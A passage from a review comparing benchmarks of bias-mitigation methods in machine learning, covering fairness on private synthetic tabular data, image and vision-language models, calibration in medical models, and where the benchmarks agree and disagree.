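| Demographic parity | −0.088 | 74.4% |
| Accuracy | +0.020 | 40.0% |

A method that brought approval rates closer together thus often moved the groups' accuracies further apart.

Angelozzi and Arcolezi found that post-processing gave the best trade-offs between error and unfairness. They combined the two, with equal weights, into one distance from a perfect model. By this score, the better of two post-processing methods beat the best pre-processing method in 73% of comparisons and the better in-processing method in 79%. They attribute this to post-processing adjusting the predictions directly, without having to learn a correction from noisy data.

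The post-processing methods had used real records to set their adjustments, but the conclusion was the same when they used private records. Tuning the in-processing methods improved some results but did not change the overall ranking.

The conclusion about in-processing rests on two methods, both variants of the reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues, so the benchmark doesn't test penalties or adversarial training. The post-processing methods that performed best also need each person's group at prediction time. The significance tests cover about 21,000 pairs for the first claim and 11,000 for each comparison of stages, but many pairs share the same model and all come from four datasets. The results are therefore less certain to hold on a new dataset than the tiny p-values suggest.

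Results also depend on the generator. When MST was used instead of AIM, the fairness methods still reduced gaps, but accuracy stayed well below that reached with real data, even at the weakest privacy setting.

### Image models and carefully tuned plain training

Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) ran the largest of these comparisons outside tabular data, reported in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*. They compared plain training with 13 other methods on seven image datasets, tuning each method separately on each dataset. This took more than 10,000 GPU hours. They criticise FFB for too little tuning and ABCFair for fixed settings.

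Their main conclusion is that many fairness methods don't reliably beat well-tuned plain training. That conclusion depends on how they choose models. For plain training, they pick the model whose two group accuracies are closest to the best seen for each group. For the other methods, they prefer models that raise both groups' accuracy. This rule disadvantages methods that equalise approval rates but lose some accuracy.

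Their results for detecting wavy hair in CelebA, with gender as the attribute, show the difference. The last column assumes that their parity score is 100 minus the gap, which fits FFB's gap of 33.9 on the same task.

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy gap | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 86.6% | 6.8 | 32.8 |
| RandAugment | 86.7% | 6.8 | 32.6 |
| GapReg | 85.6% | 5.9 | 24.1 |
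| MCDP | 80.3% | 7.5 | 6.9 |

GapReg and MCDP both penalise group differences. MCDP cuts the parity gap by almost 26 points but lowers accuracy by 6 points, so it is a better choice than plain training for someone who needs demographic parity.

Tan and colleagues recommend RandAugment, which randomly distorts the training images and ignores the sensitive attribute. It raised average performance on all seven datasets, but it narrowed the performance gap between groups on only two. The recommendation therefore rests mainly on better results for both groups.

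The benchmark also shows that validation results can easily mislead. A method called DFR improved validation performance for both groups on all seven datasets, but improved test performance for both groups on only two.

Tan and colleagues advise caution with datasets built around a misleading visual cue. On Waterbirds, where the background usually reveals the type of bird, many methods improved both accuracy and fairness. Improving both was harder on photographs grouped by gender, race or age. They also advise caution with coloured digits, the kind of data on which FERMI had its largest lead over other methods.

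One of the seven tasks has a non-binary target. It classifies faces into seven ethnic groups, with gender as the attribute. The accuracy gap was already only 0.9 points with plain training, so this task is a weak test of how the methods handle several classes.

Large vision-language models tested without further training weren't fairer when they were larger. As LLaVA-1.6 grew from 7 to 34 billion parameters, its average accuracy rose from 68.2% to 70.8%, but the gap between groups rose from 3.9 to 7.3 points.

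The benchmark uses AUROC to measure performance on its two skin-lesion datasets. Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, object that AUROC shows only how well a model ranks patients. A model could rank men and women equally well and still give women twice the correct risk. They audited the top three models from a 2020 melanoma competition and found that they often overestimated risk and were poorly calibrated on new data. Their study doesn't compare fairness-aware training methods, but their objection applies to benchmarks that do.

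### What each benchmark varied

| Benchmark | Metric | Attributes | Targets | Batch size | Code for the same method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFB (Han and colleagues) | Nine fairness metrics | Binary, usually two per dataset | Binary | Fixed for each dataset | One version |
| ABCFair (Defrance and colleagues) | Seven criteria, hard and soft | Three formats | Binary | Fixed for each dataset | One version |
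| Constrained training (Kliachkin and colleagues) | Three criteria and a distance between score distributions | Two groups or five | Binary | Not varied as a factor | One version |
| Private synthetic data (Angelozzi and Arcolezi) | Three gaps | Binary | Binary | Not varied | One version |
| Images (Tan and colleagues) | Four criteria | Binary | Six binary, one with seven classes | Varied for plain training | One version |

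No benchmark varied all five. Tan and colleagues found that batch size had only a weak or inconsistent effect, but they studied plain training, which has no fairness penalty whose gradient could be biased. Ganesh and colleagues varied batch size for fairness methods, but only on tabular data.

Other recent comparisons fill few of these gaps. Oldfield and colleagues tested four pre-processing methods on five tabular datasets. *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (2025) covers three regression methods for continuous targets and eight classification methods, but most of these are post-processing.

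The benchmarks agree most clearly that fairness scores are noisy. FFB found that fairness varied more than accuracy during training on tabular and image data, and DFR's failure on test data shows the risk of selecting models on such noisy scores. Cruz and Hardt, ABCFair and the benchmark on private data all found that post-processing does well when the output is a hard decision and the group is known. In ABCFair, that advantage didn't extend to soft outputs.

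The benchmarks disagree about the reductions method. In ABCFair, the method's accuracy on hard decisions never exceeded 72.3%, even at the loosest fairness limits, compared with 78.8% for the untreated model. Angelozzi and Arcolezi found that its accuracy stayed close to that of an untreated model. A loosely constrained model should be nearly as accurate as an unconstrained one, so ABCFair's result is probably due to its version of the code, the underlying classifier or the constraint strengths it tried. Running both versions of the code on the same data with the same classifier would help identify the cause, but none of the five benchmarks compared two implementations of one method.
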